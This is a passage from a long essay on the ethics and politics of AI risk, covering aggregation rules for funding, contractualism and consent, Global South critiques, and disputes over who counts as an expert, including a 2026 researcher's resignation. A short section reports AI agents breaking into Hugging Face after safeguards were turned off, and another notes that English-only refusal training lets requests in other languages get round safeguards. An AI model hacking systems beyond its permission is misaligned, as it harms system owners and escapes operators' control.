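| Rule | Gain from A | Gain from B | B wins if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up wellbeing | 1 million × 9 = 9 million | *p* × 8 billion × 64 = *p* × 512 billion | 0.0018% |
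| Add up square roots | 1 million × (5 − 4) = 1 million | *p* × 8 billion × 8 = *p* × 64 billion | 0.0016% |
| Compare single persons | 9 | 64*p* | 14% |

Giving priority to the worse off makes B slightly more attractive here. The catastrophe would take people from 64 to 0, through levels lower than anyone in programme A has reached, and the square-root rule gives those last units heavy weight. The rule favours A more than plain addition does only if the square roots of A's beneficiaries' starting and final levels add up to less than 8, the square root of 64. In the example they add up to 9. If A instead raised people from 1 to 10, the sum would be about 4.2, and B would have to lower the risk by 0.0034%, roughly twice what a utilitarian would require.

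So a prioritarian can favour A if its beneficiaries are desperate enough, but a factor of two is small beside the factor of 8,000 between the first and last rows of the table, which is the number of people B protects for each person A helps. Critics who want present harms to come first therefore need more than concern for the worst off. They have to deny that billions of small claims add up to a large one, or argue that *p* is tiny.

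In Curran's own example, which has the same structure, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or give to AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 100 million people. It would save 50 lives on average, 40 more than the treatment, but each person would gain only one chance in two million of being saved. Anyone who compares people one at a time will pay for the patients. Curran argues that if this way of comparing is right, people have no duty to prefer projects for the far future, and may not even be permitted to. She is discussing charity towards future people and leaves prudential reasons aside, so her argument doesn't rule out self-protection by people who expect AI to kill them.

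Refusing to add up different people's complaints also has an unpleasant consequence. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, links contractualism to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that supplies bed nets. A critic responding to the post imagines that Mary has a rare fatal disease and that curing her would cost a billion dollars, or about $3 for each of 330 million Americans. Nobody's complaint about losing $3 comes close to Mary's complaint about dying, so it seems that everyone must pay. The critic thinks this result is bad enough to reject contractualism as a way to share out limited resources, because the same billion could save a great many other people.

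Some philosophers have proposed a compromise called partial aggregation, under which many fairly serious harms can together outweigh one very serious harm, but trivial harms never can. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim (the tenth is another invented figure). Each person's claim to programme B then counts once 64*p* reaches 0.9, when *p* is about 1.4%. From that point, the 8 billion claims to programme B easily outweigh the one million competing claims.

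This depends on discounting each death for its improbability *before* asking whether it is serious enough to count. If we asked only how bad the harm would be, a tiny risk of death could count, and B would win at a far lower *p*. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) is about how partial aggregation should deal with risk. The answer matters a great deal for AI, since most estimates of what a research programme could achieve would lie between the two thresholds.

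### Small risks to everyone

The contractualist row of the table is based on people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, an approach known as *ex ante*. Its leading defender is Frick (2015) in *Contractualism and social risk*. One of his cases, which Rüger retells, concerns a virus that will kill a million children. The first vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. Frick would choose the second, because he could tell every child, including those who die, that he had done what was best for her given what he knew.

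Scanlon originally looked at outcomes instead, an approach known as *ex post*. The second vaccine will fail to protect about 1,000 children, and at least one of them will almost certainly die of the virus. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so on this approach we should choose the first vaccine.

Rüger uses a hypothetical case to argue that Frick's approach makes too much depend on ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 made of strong glass and one, holding Zeta, made of weak glass. You must let him either shoot at the weak box, which will kill Zeta, or shoot at the 25 strong boxes, which will disfigure the people inside and leave each with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, both kinds of contractualist will save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is about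 9.6 under the first option and 9.5 under the second, so someone following Frick's rule would let Zeta die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change the choice.

His objection makes no difference to a risk of extinction, so it does not help programme B, even though that programme's beneficiaries are all anonymous too. The second vaccine works or fails for each child independently, so a tiny risk to each child makes it nearly certain that somebody will die. But extinction kills everyone or no one, so the chance that somebody dies of it is no larger than the chance that any given person does. Under either approach, the strongest complaint against neglecting programme B is one death discounted by *p*.

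Many of AI's present harms are more like the vaccine. Suppose hospitals use diagnostic software on 100 million people, and it kills one in 100,000. About 1,000 will die, and an *ex post* contractualist will give full weight to the complaint of the unluckiest among them. The critics' ranking is easier to defend on this view than on a simple count of victims.

Here *p* is the amount by which a programme lowers the chance of catastrophe, not the chance itself. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has repeatedly put the chance that AI dooms humanity or that things go very badly at 25%. Even if that whole 25% were the chance of extinction, a programme would have to remove more than half of it to pass the 14% threshold. No single research grant could plausibly do that, but an enforceable worldwide ban on superintelligence perhaps could, if the danger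 is that large. Someone who refuses to add up small claims might therefore reject the grant and support the ban.

### Srinivasan's objection

In 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected to the whole exercise in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her London Review of Books review of *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. She described a recent conference of the movement at Google's headquarters, where talk of existential risk had taken up much of the programme, and drew out the conclusion: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

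She was partly criticizing the arithmetic that O'Neil later attacked, here based on Bostrom's estimate that 10⁵² people might live in the future. Parfit had already argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Even though the worked example leaves out future people, B still wins under both rules that add.

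Srinivasan's point about bed nets applies even if only people alive today count. MacAskill estimated that nets save a life for about $3,400, so a million dollars would save roughly 294 people. The same million spent on AI research would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 27 million. No one can estimate a grant's effect that precisely. Srinivasan argued that a calculation becomes less useful as its inputs become less certain, and that the people doing it can easily arrive at the answer they want.

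Doubt about *p* doesn't always favour programme A, and a funder should worry less about whether B is likely to succeed than about whether it is likely to do more good than harm. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that B will lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 90% chance that it will achieve nothing. Its expected effect is 0.01 points, still more than five times what a utilitarian requires. But if there is also a 9% chance that B will *raise* the risk by 0.1 points, the expected effect falls to 0.001 points, and A is then better under both rules that add. Backfiring is a real possibility in this field, because fear of AI helped to motivate the founding of the companies that now lead the race to build it.

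The rest of Srinivasan's essay is about power, and its objection does not depend on the value of *p*. She complained that effective altruists take the world as given and look for the best single intervention, so they overlook trade, debt, war, exploitation and other causes of continuing need. She thought the movement studied power only "to better align itself with it". MacAskill had met women at a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats fistula, an injury often caused by childbirth. He later decided not to give to the hospital's main benefactor because his money could do more elsewhere. He wrote that giving out of personal connection would be unfair to the people he could have helped more. Srinivasan asked whether it was any fairer to the women that their condition was too expensive to be worth funding. Someone whose wrongful arrest would be slow and costly to put right could ask the same about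 programme B.

In *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, an effective altruist rejected the reviewer's suggestion that people in Silicon Valley support AI research because they like to think their work is important. The reply was that the people who ran the movement's main organisations had first focused on poverty, that hardly any had a background in technology, and that years of argument had changed their minds. This is a good answer for those people, but it doesn't cover the donors the reviewer named, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, who all made their money in technology.

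The author conceded that the movement was probably biased towards the political status quo, and suggested judging reform like any other project, by multiplying the value of a changed system by one's chance of bringing it about. The author worried most that reform might be worthwhile if everyone worked for it but a poor use of any one person's time. A movement that advises people one by one would then overlook reform. The same could be true of AI. A single company that stops may achieve little while its rivals continue, even though all of them would be safer if they stopped together.

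### Whether catastrophe would fall on everyone alike

The example assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, but some of the people building AI have planned to survive one. In 2016 Sam Altman described his preparations for disaster to The New Yorker, in remarks that Fortune (2023) later quoted. He and his friends had discussed dangers including man-made viruses and AI uprisings that set nations fighting over scarce resources. His preparations included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks from the Israeli army and land in Big Sur, California, that he could fly to, though Smith observed that most people have no such land.

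In January 2023, Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights-out for all of us" (Bove 2023, in Fortune). Business Insider reported that he later said at a Wall Street Journal event that he had "structures" but wouldn't call them a bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. Although these remarks sound different from his earlier ones, the two are compatible, because antibiotics and a remote farm help in a pandemic or a war but not against a machine that kills everyone.

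Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also had a war in mind when he told his team in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI, with entry optional. Karen Hao reports this in her book *Empire of AI*. According to Fortune (2025), he reasoned that governments everywhere would want the technology, so the scientists would need protection. The bunker was meant to shelter the people who had made the technology, but everyone outside would have faced the same conflict unprotected.

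In disasters short of extinction, money would buy protection, and the poor might suffer first. If AI made it easier to engineer a virus, rich countries would probably get the vaccine sooner, as they did with covid-19. If AI agents brought down a banking system, people without savings would be the first to go hungry.

The worked example can allow for this by supposing that the richest tenth of humanity escapes unharmed and the other 7.2 billion people die. In the last row of the table, those 7.2 billion are also poorer than before, at 36 instead of 64. These figures are invented too.

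| Catastrophe | Add up wellbeing | Add up square roots | Compare single persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills all 8 billion, at 64 | 0.0018% | 0.0016% | 14% |
| Spares the richest tenth; kills the rest, at 64 | 0.0020% | 0.0017% | 14% |
| Spares the richest tenth; kills the rest, at 36 | 0.0035% | 0.0023% | 25% |

The result hardly changes for a catastrophe that spares the rich, because most people are not rich. When the victims are poorer, the prioritarian's threshold falls further below the utilitarian's, as one would expect from a rule that favours the worse off. But all the thresholds rise, so under every rule a catastrophe is less worth preventing when it kills poorer people, because by these measures they have less to lose. Critics who think that AI risk work undervalues the poor could fairly object to any method with that result. A prioritarian who looked at whole lives could partly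 avoid it, because someone who dies young after a hard life has had little, so the years she loses would carry extra weight.

Unequal exposure undermines the claim that disaster strikes rich and poor alike, but it also gives poor people a particular stake in preventing disasters that only some people would survive. A critic who expects AI to hurt the disadvantaged first therefore has a reason to support that work, provided it aims at the disasters the disadvantaged would not survive.

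### Fairness between countries

The same dispute takes place between rich and poor countries. In *A new writing series* (February 2025), which introduces a set of Brookings Institution commentaries, Okolo charges that the dominant approach to AI safety mainly serves technological institutions and people in high-income nations. She argues that it often ranks abstract future scenarios above harms to marginalised communities. She writes on behalf of what she calls the Global Majority, which covers Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East, Oceania and most of Asia.

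Okolo's evidence is mainly about who takes part. African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. Brunei, Laos, East Timor and Myanmar are absent from discussions of AI safety, and no Caribbean country outside Latin America had published a national AI strategy. Governments in these regions increasingly buy AI designed by companies elsewhere and run it on those companies' computers. Okolo also objects to standard tests of language models that rely on American law, history and culture. She would add exams such as West Africa's school-leaving certificate and Thailand's medical licensing test.

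These facts support the accusations about membership and authority better than the one about interest. Some of the tests she criticises, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU, measure what a model knows, so their American slant is some evidence of whom the models will serve well but says little about safety research. Her point about language is stronger, and people who fear catastrophe should take it up. If developers use mainly English examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, it may comply when someone asks in Hausa or Quechua. That would expose speakers of those languages to more harm and let anyone with a translation program get round the safeguard.

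Okolo's survey also includes people whom her criticism doesn't fit. She lists AI safety groups in Cape Town, Colombia, Brazil and across Asia, and the ILINA Program, which trains African safety researchers. ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is the lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. The report directly counters Okolo's criticism by treating the most advanced systems as a concern for the South too.

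Brookings itself later published a similar reply. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* argues that AI's risks will probably fall hardest on states with fewer resources to absorb a shock. It also notes that the British summit in 2023 concentrated on the safety of the most advanced models, while the Paris summit in 2025 concentrated on innovation and investment. The African summit in Kigali that year emphasised development and gave less attention to systemic risk. So at least some African governments, unlike both camps, put getting the technology first. This is understandable, since use of AI still lags in many poorer countries, but a government in a hurry to catch up may overlook present harms as easily as future ones.

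Another reply is that safety is a public good: nobody can be excluded from it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. If a laboratory in London prevents extinction, people in Laos survive too, even if they paid nothing. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers how far this idea applies to advanced AI, drawing lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. The idea fits the prevention of extinction well but the testing of chatbots badly, because a test in English does little for someone who speaks only Lao. Even where the idea fits, it doesn't settle who chooses which public goods to produce, or who bears the burden if safety means slower access to useful technology.

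Governments may be less divided over catastrophe than Okolo's essay suggests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI policy mainly by who gets access to the best models and on what terms. But it finds growing agreement on the most catastrophic risks, and cites safety frameworks from China and the United Arab Emirates and new laws in Brazil and South Korea. Agreement among major powers is weak evidence about the views of the smallest and poorest states, which have the least influence over what those powers agree.

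### Risk imposed without consent

Altman himself raised the complaint about consent in 2016. He said that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why people like him got to decide what happened to him, as The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* recounts.

This complaint differs from the question of whom to help. Programmes A and B both rescue people from a danger that somebody else created, whereas a company that builds a hazardous machine creates the danger itself. Most people think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out, but none of the three rules in the tables accounts for this difference. The complaint is also aimed more at AI companies than at AI risk work, much of which is an attempt to stop those companies.

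Smith asks why anyone would build something they thought had a 25% chance of wiping out humanity. He considers the hope of immortality, for which someone who cared only about himself might accept the gamble. But he thinks the main reason is the belief that somebody worse will build it otherwise. MacAskill once defended lucrative but harmful jobs with a similar argument, that another banker would do the damage anyway. According to Srinivasan, MacAskill and his colleagues had retreated from this argument by 2015, partly because someone who goes into banking may increase the number of bankers. Likewise, a company that joins the race to build AI may speed up the others.

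Frick's theory suggests that a company can justify a gamble to each person if, before anyone knows the result, the gamble is in every person's interest. Suppose everyone's welfare is at 64, death counts as 0, and superintelligence carries a 10% chance of killing them all. An investor who will rise to 80 if it goes well can expect 72, so the gamble is good for her. A warehouse worker who will rise only to 68 can expect about 61, so the gamble is bad for him. In this invented case, the company owes the worker either less danger or a bigger share of the gains. Even if the gamble were good for everyone, the company would still be taking it without asking them, and a surgeon who operates without permission wrongs the patient even when the operation is in her interest.

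The obvious objection is that people impose most risks on others without asking permission. Every driver puts pedestrians in danger, and if each pedestrian had a veto, nobody could drive. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the resulting dilemma for contractualists. If they allow objections based on actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

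Driving is easier to accept because most pedestrians also benefit from cars, and drivers must carry insurance that compensates the people they injure. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* approach can't explain why victims should receive that money, since it has already justified the risk to them. Requiring compensation as a condition of using AI to assess loans or diagnose disease would give people a remedy for present harms. Nobody could pay or receive compensation after an extinction, so permission to impose the risk would have to come beforehand, presumably from governments that can answer for their citizens.

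The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes that contractualists should count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. On that view, people have some complaint about a dangerous AI project even if it ends well. But they can also complain about a ban, because a patient who dies of a disease that a safe superintelligence would have cured didn't consent to the delay. Her complaint is weaker if stopping a dangerous project only fails to rescue her, while continuing would endanger everyone else. It becomes stronger as the danger shrinks, so people who want a ban owe her evidence that the risk is large.

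## Who counts as an expert on AI danger

A government deciding whether to permit superintelligence needs to know how dangerous it is, but many of the people best placed to judge work for the companies the government would have to restrain. The charge of elitism then becomes a question about whose judgement is accepted as knowledge and who may act on it. Sociologists were debating this question long before chatbots existed, and their standard cases concern sheep, gravitational waves and beef.

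### Three ideas about expertise

In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster onto the fells of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks because they assumed the caesium would bind to the soil, as it does in clay. But the soil on the fells is acid and peaty, so the caesium kept passing into the grass, and restrictions on some farms lasted for decades. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they knew things the scientists had missed. For example, the farmers warned that an experiment on fenced-in sheep would mislead, because sheep used to the open fell lose condition in a pen. Wynne concluded that the scientists had wrongly treated the farmers' local knowledge as ignorance.

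Harry Collins and Robert Evans accepted this but asked where it stopped, since if a farmer can be an expert, perhaps anyone can. In 2002 they proposed sorting people by what they can do rather than by their credentials. People with "contributory" expertise can do the work itself, as the farmers could with sheep, while people with "interactional" expertise can discuss the work with practitioners but can't do it. Collins, who had spent years among physicists looking for gravitational waves, later answered a set of questions about their field, and most of the physicists who judged the answers could not tell his from a colleague's. Collins and Evans gave both kinds of expert a special say only on technical questions, and gave everyone, as a citizen, a say in what society should do about the answers.

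Sheila Jasanoff was more worried about what experts leave out. Until 1996, British ministers assured the public that beef was safe. That year they announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. In a 2003 essay, Jasanoff called for "technologies of humility", which are ways of making policy when outcomes can't be predicted. She wanted officials to ask how they had framed a problem, who was most vulnerable, who would gain and lose, and how they would learn from mistakes.

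People who argue about whose AI warnings to believe rarely cite these theories, but they often draw the same distinctions.

### Who does the work and who is heard

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors published a study of the culture of AI safety in 2024, in the same journal as Gebru and Torres's history. They argued that the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions sustain one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, take career advice from the same circle, cite its forecasts and enter its competitions, while meeting few people with a reason to disagree.

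The demographic evidence is indirect. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, a group that overlaps with the AI safety community but isn't identical to it, and finds that most are men and roughly three-quarters are white. This supports the charge about membership, but the surveys don't show how the people who set the agenda compare with the respondents.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers with others in their own field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety specialists, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. They also described the links between the fields as fragile, because a few well-connected authors account for most of them. To check such results, they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels while keeping the network of co-authors unchanged.

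| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs that five steps of co-authorship can connect | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The first two rows give little support to the claim of fragility. Random labels produce nearly the same dependence on a few people, so that dependence mostly reflects how co-authorship works in machine learning. The third row is better evidence of a divide, since real safety and ethics researchers are harder to connect than randomly labelled ones. But researchers can read each other's work without writing together, and the study left out preprints and company reports.

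Access to government has attracted more anger than access to journals. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was backing a fellowship that placed AI staff in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards the risk of extinction and away from present harms. Closing its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 had left Congress dependent on such offers. A legislator with no technical staff has little reason to refuse a free expert and will struggle to judge that expert.

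That same month more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, about his AI safety summit. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Like Wynne, they objected that officials had consulted the wrong people about a problem others lived with.

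Since then the worriers' influence has become harder to describe as a quiet takeover. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, still credits them with "lots of pull in Washington". But in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that this influence backfired. By insisting that AI was about to change everything, they helped persuade officials that the state must have it, but the officials ignored their warnings about its danger. When Dario Amodei resisted the use of his company's models for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human control, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to Sam Altman.

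By October 2026 their connections had also become a liability. *AI #189*, on the blog thezvi, says that the main strategy of AI safety's opponents is to attack anyone linked to it personally, and that effective altruism is their chief target. The blog's author welcomed the choice of Jay Clayton to lead a new federal taskforce on AI, mainly out of relief, given who else had been in the running. That relief suggests the field had not captured the government.

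The organisations behind the 2023 letter have also seen little progress. In Prospect's *Letters* (2026), Jasleen Chaggar of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch writes that Britain has weakened its protections against automated decisions. Her examples include shops that blacklist customers because of facial recognition errors, and a health service algorithm that passed over young people waiting for liver transplants.

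### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic and explained why on X. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

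Colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff hold this belief. Hubinger, still an employee, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and added that current models pose no such threat. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable systems, also supported the thread in a personal capacity.

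Coxon had made several claims at once, and his job qualified him to speak about some of them much better than others.

| Claim | Who is placed to know | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Many people who build AI fear it could kill everyone | Coxon and his colleagues | Anonymous surveys of staff |
| The companies are racing | Their staff and managers | Internal plans and safety records |
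| AI may soon improve itself faster than people can supervise it | Laboratory researchers and independent evaluators | Repeated tests and data on research speed |
| Such a system could kill everyone | Virologists, soldiers and engineers as well as AI researchers | Detailed scenarios that specialists can attack |
| The gamble is not worth taking | No profession in particular | Public debate and a vote |

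Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, judges the thread in much the same way. He accepts Coxon's account of how people at the two companies think, and treats Hubinger's reply as corroboration, but he sees less reason to believe that such people understand how the world works outside their technical specialty. He argues that anyone who predicts a war between people and machines should know something about war, and says he has never seen anyone worried about AI give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing every human.

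This is the best of the objections to Coxon because it identifies the missing knowledge, but it is incomplete. A virologist can say how hard it would be to make a disease that kills everyone, but not what a mind far better at virology would find easy. Marcus grants that superintelligence will presumably exist eventually, so his confidence that people would survive it rests, like Coxon's fear, on a judgement about unfamiliar abilities.

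Coxon's own statements were also more careful than the headlines about him. He told CNN that there is no risk of extinction right now. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later. These statements are hard to reconcile with his charge that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he considers joining the race itself irresponsible, as he seems to.

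He also left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares vest after six. He gave up money by leaving, which is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. It also argues that such warnings are terrible marketing for the laboratories, since they invite pauses just as the companies prepare to sell shares to the public.

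Coxon's complaint about authority received less attention than the line about extinction. Though an insider himself, he argued that insiders should not decide, calling the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is workplace messaging software). O'Neil or Gebru could have made the same complaint.

### Objections to the coverage

The science writer Philip Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but in Prospect he faulted journalists for assuming that the people who make a technology must know best about it. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon pointed to OpenAI's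 agents breaking into Hugging Face. Ball says he could have told that story himself without inside knowledge.

He is right that nobody should mistake a public news story for a secret. But the interviewer asked about a part of Coxon's case on which a pretraining researcher has no special authority. Coxon did have inside knowledge of what his colleagues said in private. A better interviewer would have asked who said it, how many agreed and what they had written down.

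Ball also thinks that Hubinger made up his 10%, "which is not how probabilities work". This dismisses the figure too quickly, because people can use a probability to express how strongly they believe something, and a forecaster who gives many different events a 10% chance is doing well if about a tenth of them happen. However, nobody can score a forecast of extinction. Hubinger could earn some trust by publishing predictions about next year's models, but a good record on those would be only indirect evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe.

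*Big Technology* goes further and calls the risk completely unquantifiable, which would mean that nobody can call it negligible either. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the laboratories' percentages to venture capital, where investors back ten implausible plans because one might succeed. It also cautions left-leaning critics against dismissing the warnings by reflex, since developers are advancing a technology that often does things they did not intend. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), in The Nation, makes the left-wing case for alarm and calls for aggressive regulation.

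Emily Bender objects to the choice of speakers, and Ball quotes her lamenting "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argues, as Lennard did, that people who expect doom and people who expect utopia tell the same story. Journalists then ask whether the all-powerful machines will be good or bad, and rarely ask whether anyone is about to build them. As a linguist, Bender has relevant expertise on why the story persuades people. Readers imagine a mind behind fluent text because, until recently, there always was one, and companies encourage this habit when they make a chatbot say "I" or show the dots that suggest somebody is typing.

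Her point about language explains why people, including engineers, might overestimate what a chatbot understands. It is a weaker objection to the fear of agents that break into computers. A program can steal a password whether or not it has a mind, and investigators can confirm the theft without talking to the program.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much coverage of an AI incident depends on which expert a reporter calls. Many outlets said that the agents had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave a more mundane account, which Ball repeats. She said that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, had left a route to the internet by mistake, and could have stopped the agents at any time if anybody had been paying attention. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich noticed that an independent report on the attack gave the agents titles such as "coordinators"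 and "recruiters", while nobody described the company as the investigator responsible for the experiment.

Mitchell puts the blame where a regulator could act. But her account isn't very reassuring, because an off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to press it. People who fear loss of control have long worried that operators won't notice in time. The two accounts are compatible, and both support tighter rules on how companies test agents.

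In *Two dire warnings* (2026), Marcus discusses Coxon's warning but finds Terence Tao's more compelling. Tao, perhaps the most respected living mathematician, works outside the AI laboratories and fears that AI is discouraging mathematicians from collaborating and sharing their work. Much like the Cumbrian farmers, he knew first-hand what somebody else's technology was doing to his profession.

### Credentials on both sides

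Some sceptics attacked Coxon's credentials instead of his claims. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) mocked him as a 27-year-old who had held his job for four months, and dismissed Altman because his background is in investment and sales. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, defended him against people who called him entry-level, since he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Ball called Coxon and Hubinger "mere foot soldiers", which is wrong about Hubinger, who leads a research team.

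Ten years earlier, sceptics made the opposite complaint, asking why anyone should listen to people who did not build AI. The best-known people worried about AI then were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the main American association for AI research about superintelligence, Bostrom's subject. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come, and Etzioni concluded that the real experts were not worried. But he had asked them when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

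Many of the people who worry about AI now build it, and Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the podcaster Paris Marx also doubts that insiders are the most trustworthy narrators. It is reasonable to object that outsiders may lack knowledge or that insiders may have conflicts of interest, but anyone who treats both objections as decisive has ruled out every possible witness in advance.

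People who worry about AI risk also appeal to experts. Bernie Sanders told *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves warn of the danger. Ball answers that a Nobel prize does not make Hinton right about consciousness, where his claims dismay cognitive scientists, or Demis Hassabis right that AI could eliminate disease in a decade or so, a claim that dismays drug developers. Ball relies on experts as well, and wants reporters to ask the ones who know the subject. In a letter printed in *Prospect*, Paul Dixon, a doctoral student in the philosophy of AI, suspects Ball of trusting entrenched specialists who are protecting their own fields.

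### Counting experts

If individual experts are suspect, a survey of many might be more convincing. AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys. In its third, half of the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey.

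AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% responded. If all the nonrespondents would have said less than 5%, the share of invited researchers at 5% or more would be about 7%. If they would all have said 5% or more, it would be about 93%. The true share is presumably far from both limits, but we can't determine it from the survey.

Other objections are about who was surveyed and what they were asked. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, so people who specialise in AI's social harms were less likely to count as AI experts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association whose fellows Etzioni had polled, declined to take part because many questions assumed the worriers' perspective. For some, respondents had to suppose that machines would eventually outperform people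 at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk.

Critics also pointed to money from effective altruist funders. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She also thought the question of whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously deserved at least one survey. That modest defence is sound. The survey is evidence of what some AI researchers believe, but newspapers overreached when they reported it as a measurement of the danger.

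Employees have also spoken collectively. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, staff at AI companies put out a joint letter under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. A joint letter is harder to dismiss than a resignation, because nobody can put many signatures down to one young man's state of mind. But signatures from people who work together don't add up as independent observations would. If *n* people are equally well informed and each pair's errors have a correlation of *ρ*, their average judgement is worth as much as that of

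n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 100 employees and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two people. Ten specialists from different fields, with a correlation of 0.1, would be worth about five. These correlations are invented, and colleagues may also agree because they have all seen the same convincing evidence. The formula still explains why a dozen outsiders who had studied the same documents could add more than another hundred names from the same companies.

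### Democratising risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in 2021 that the study of existential risk had let a few people's values pass for expertise. Both had worked in the field themselves. Their paper, *Democratising Risk*, targets what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The field's leading definition counts the loss of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, so it depends on a view of what that potential is.
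2. The view behind it is unusual, and most of the people whose future is at stake probably do not share it.
3. The view affects which dangers researchers rank highest and which remedies they will consider.
4. People who believe that astronomical value is at stake may accept dangerous remedies, such as pervasive surveillance.
5. Researchers should therefore study how extinction might happen separately from the ethics of why it matters, recruit more widely, and open their policy recommendations to democratic judgement.

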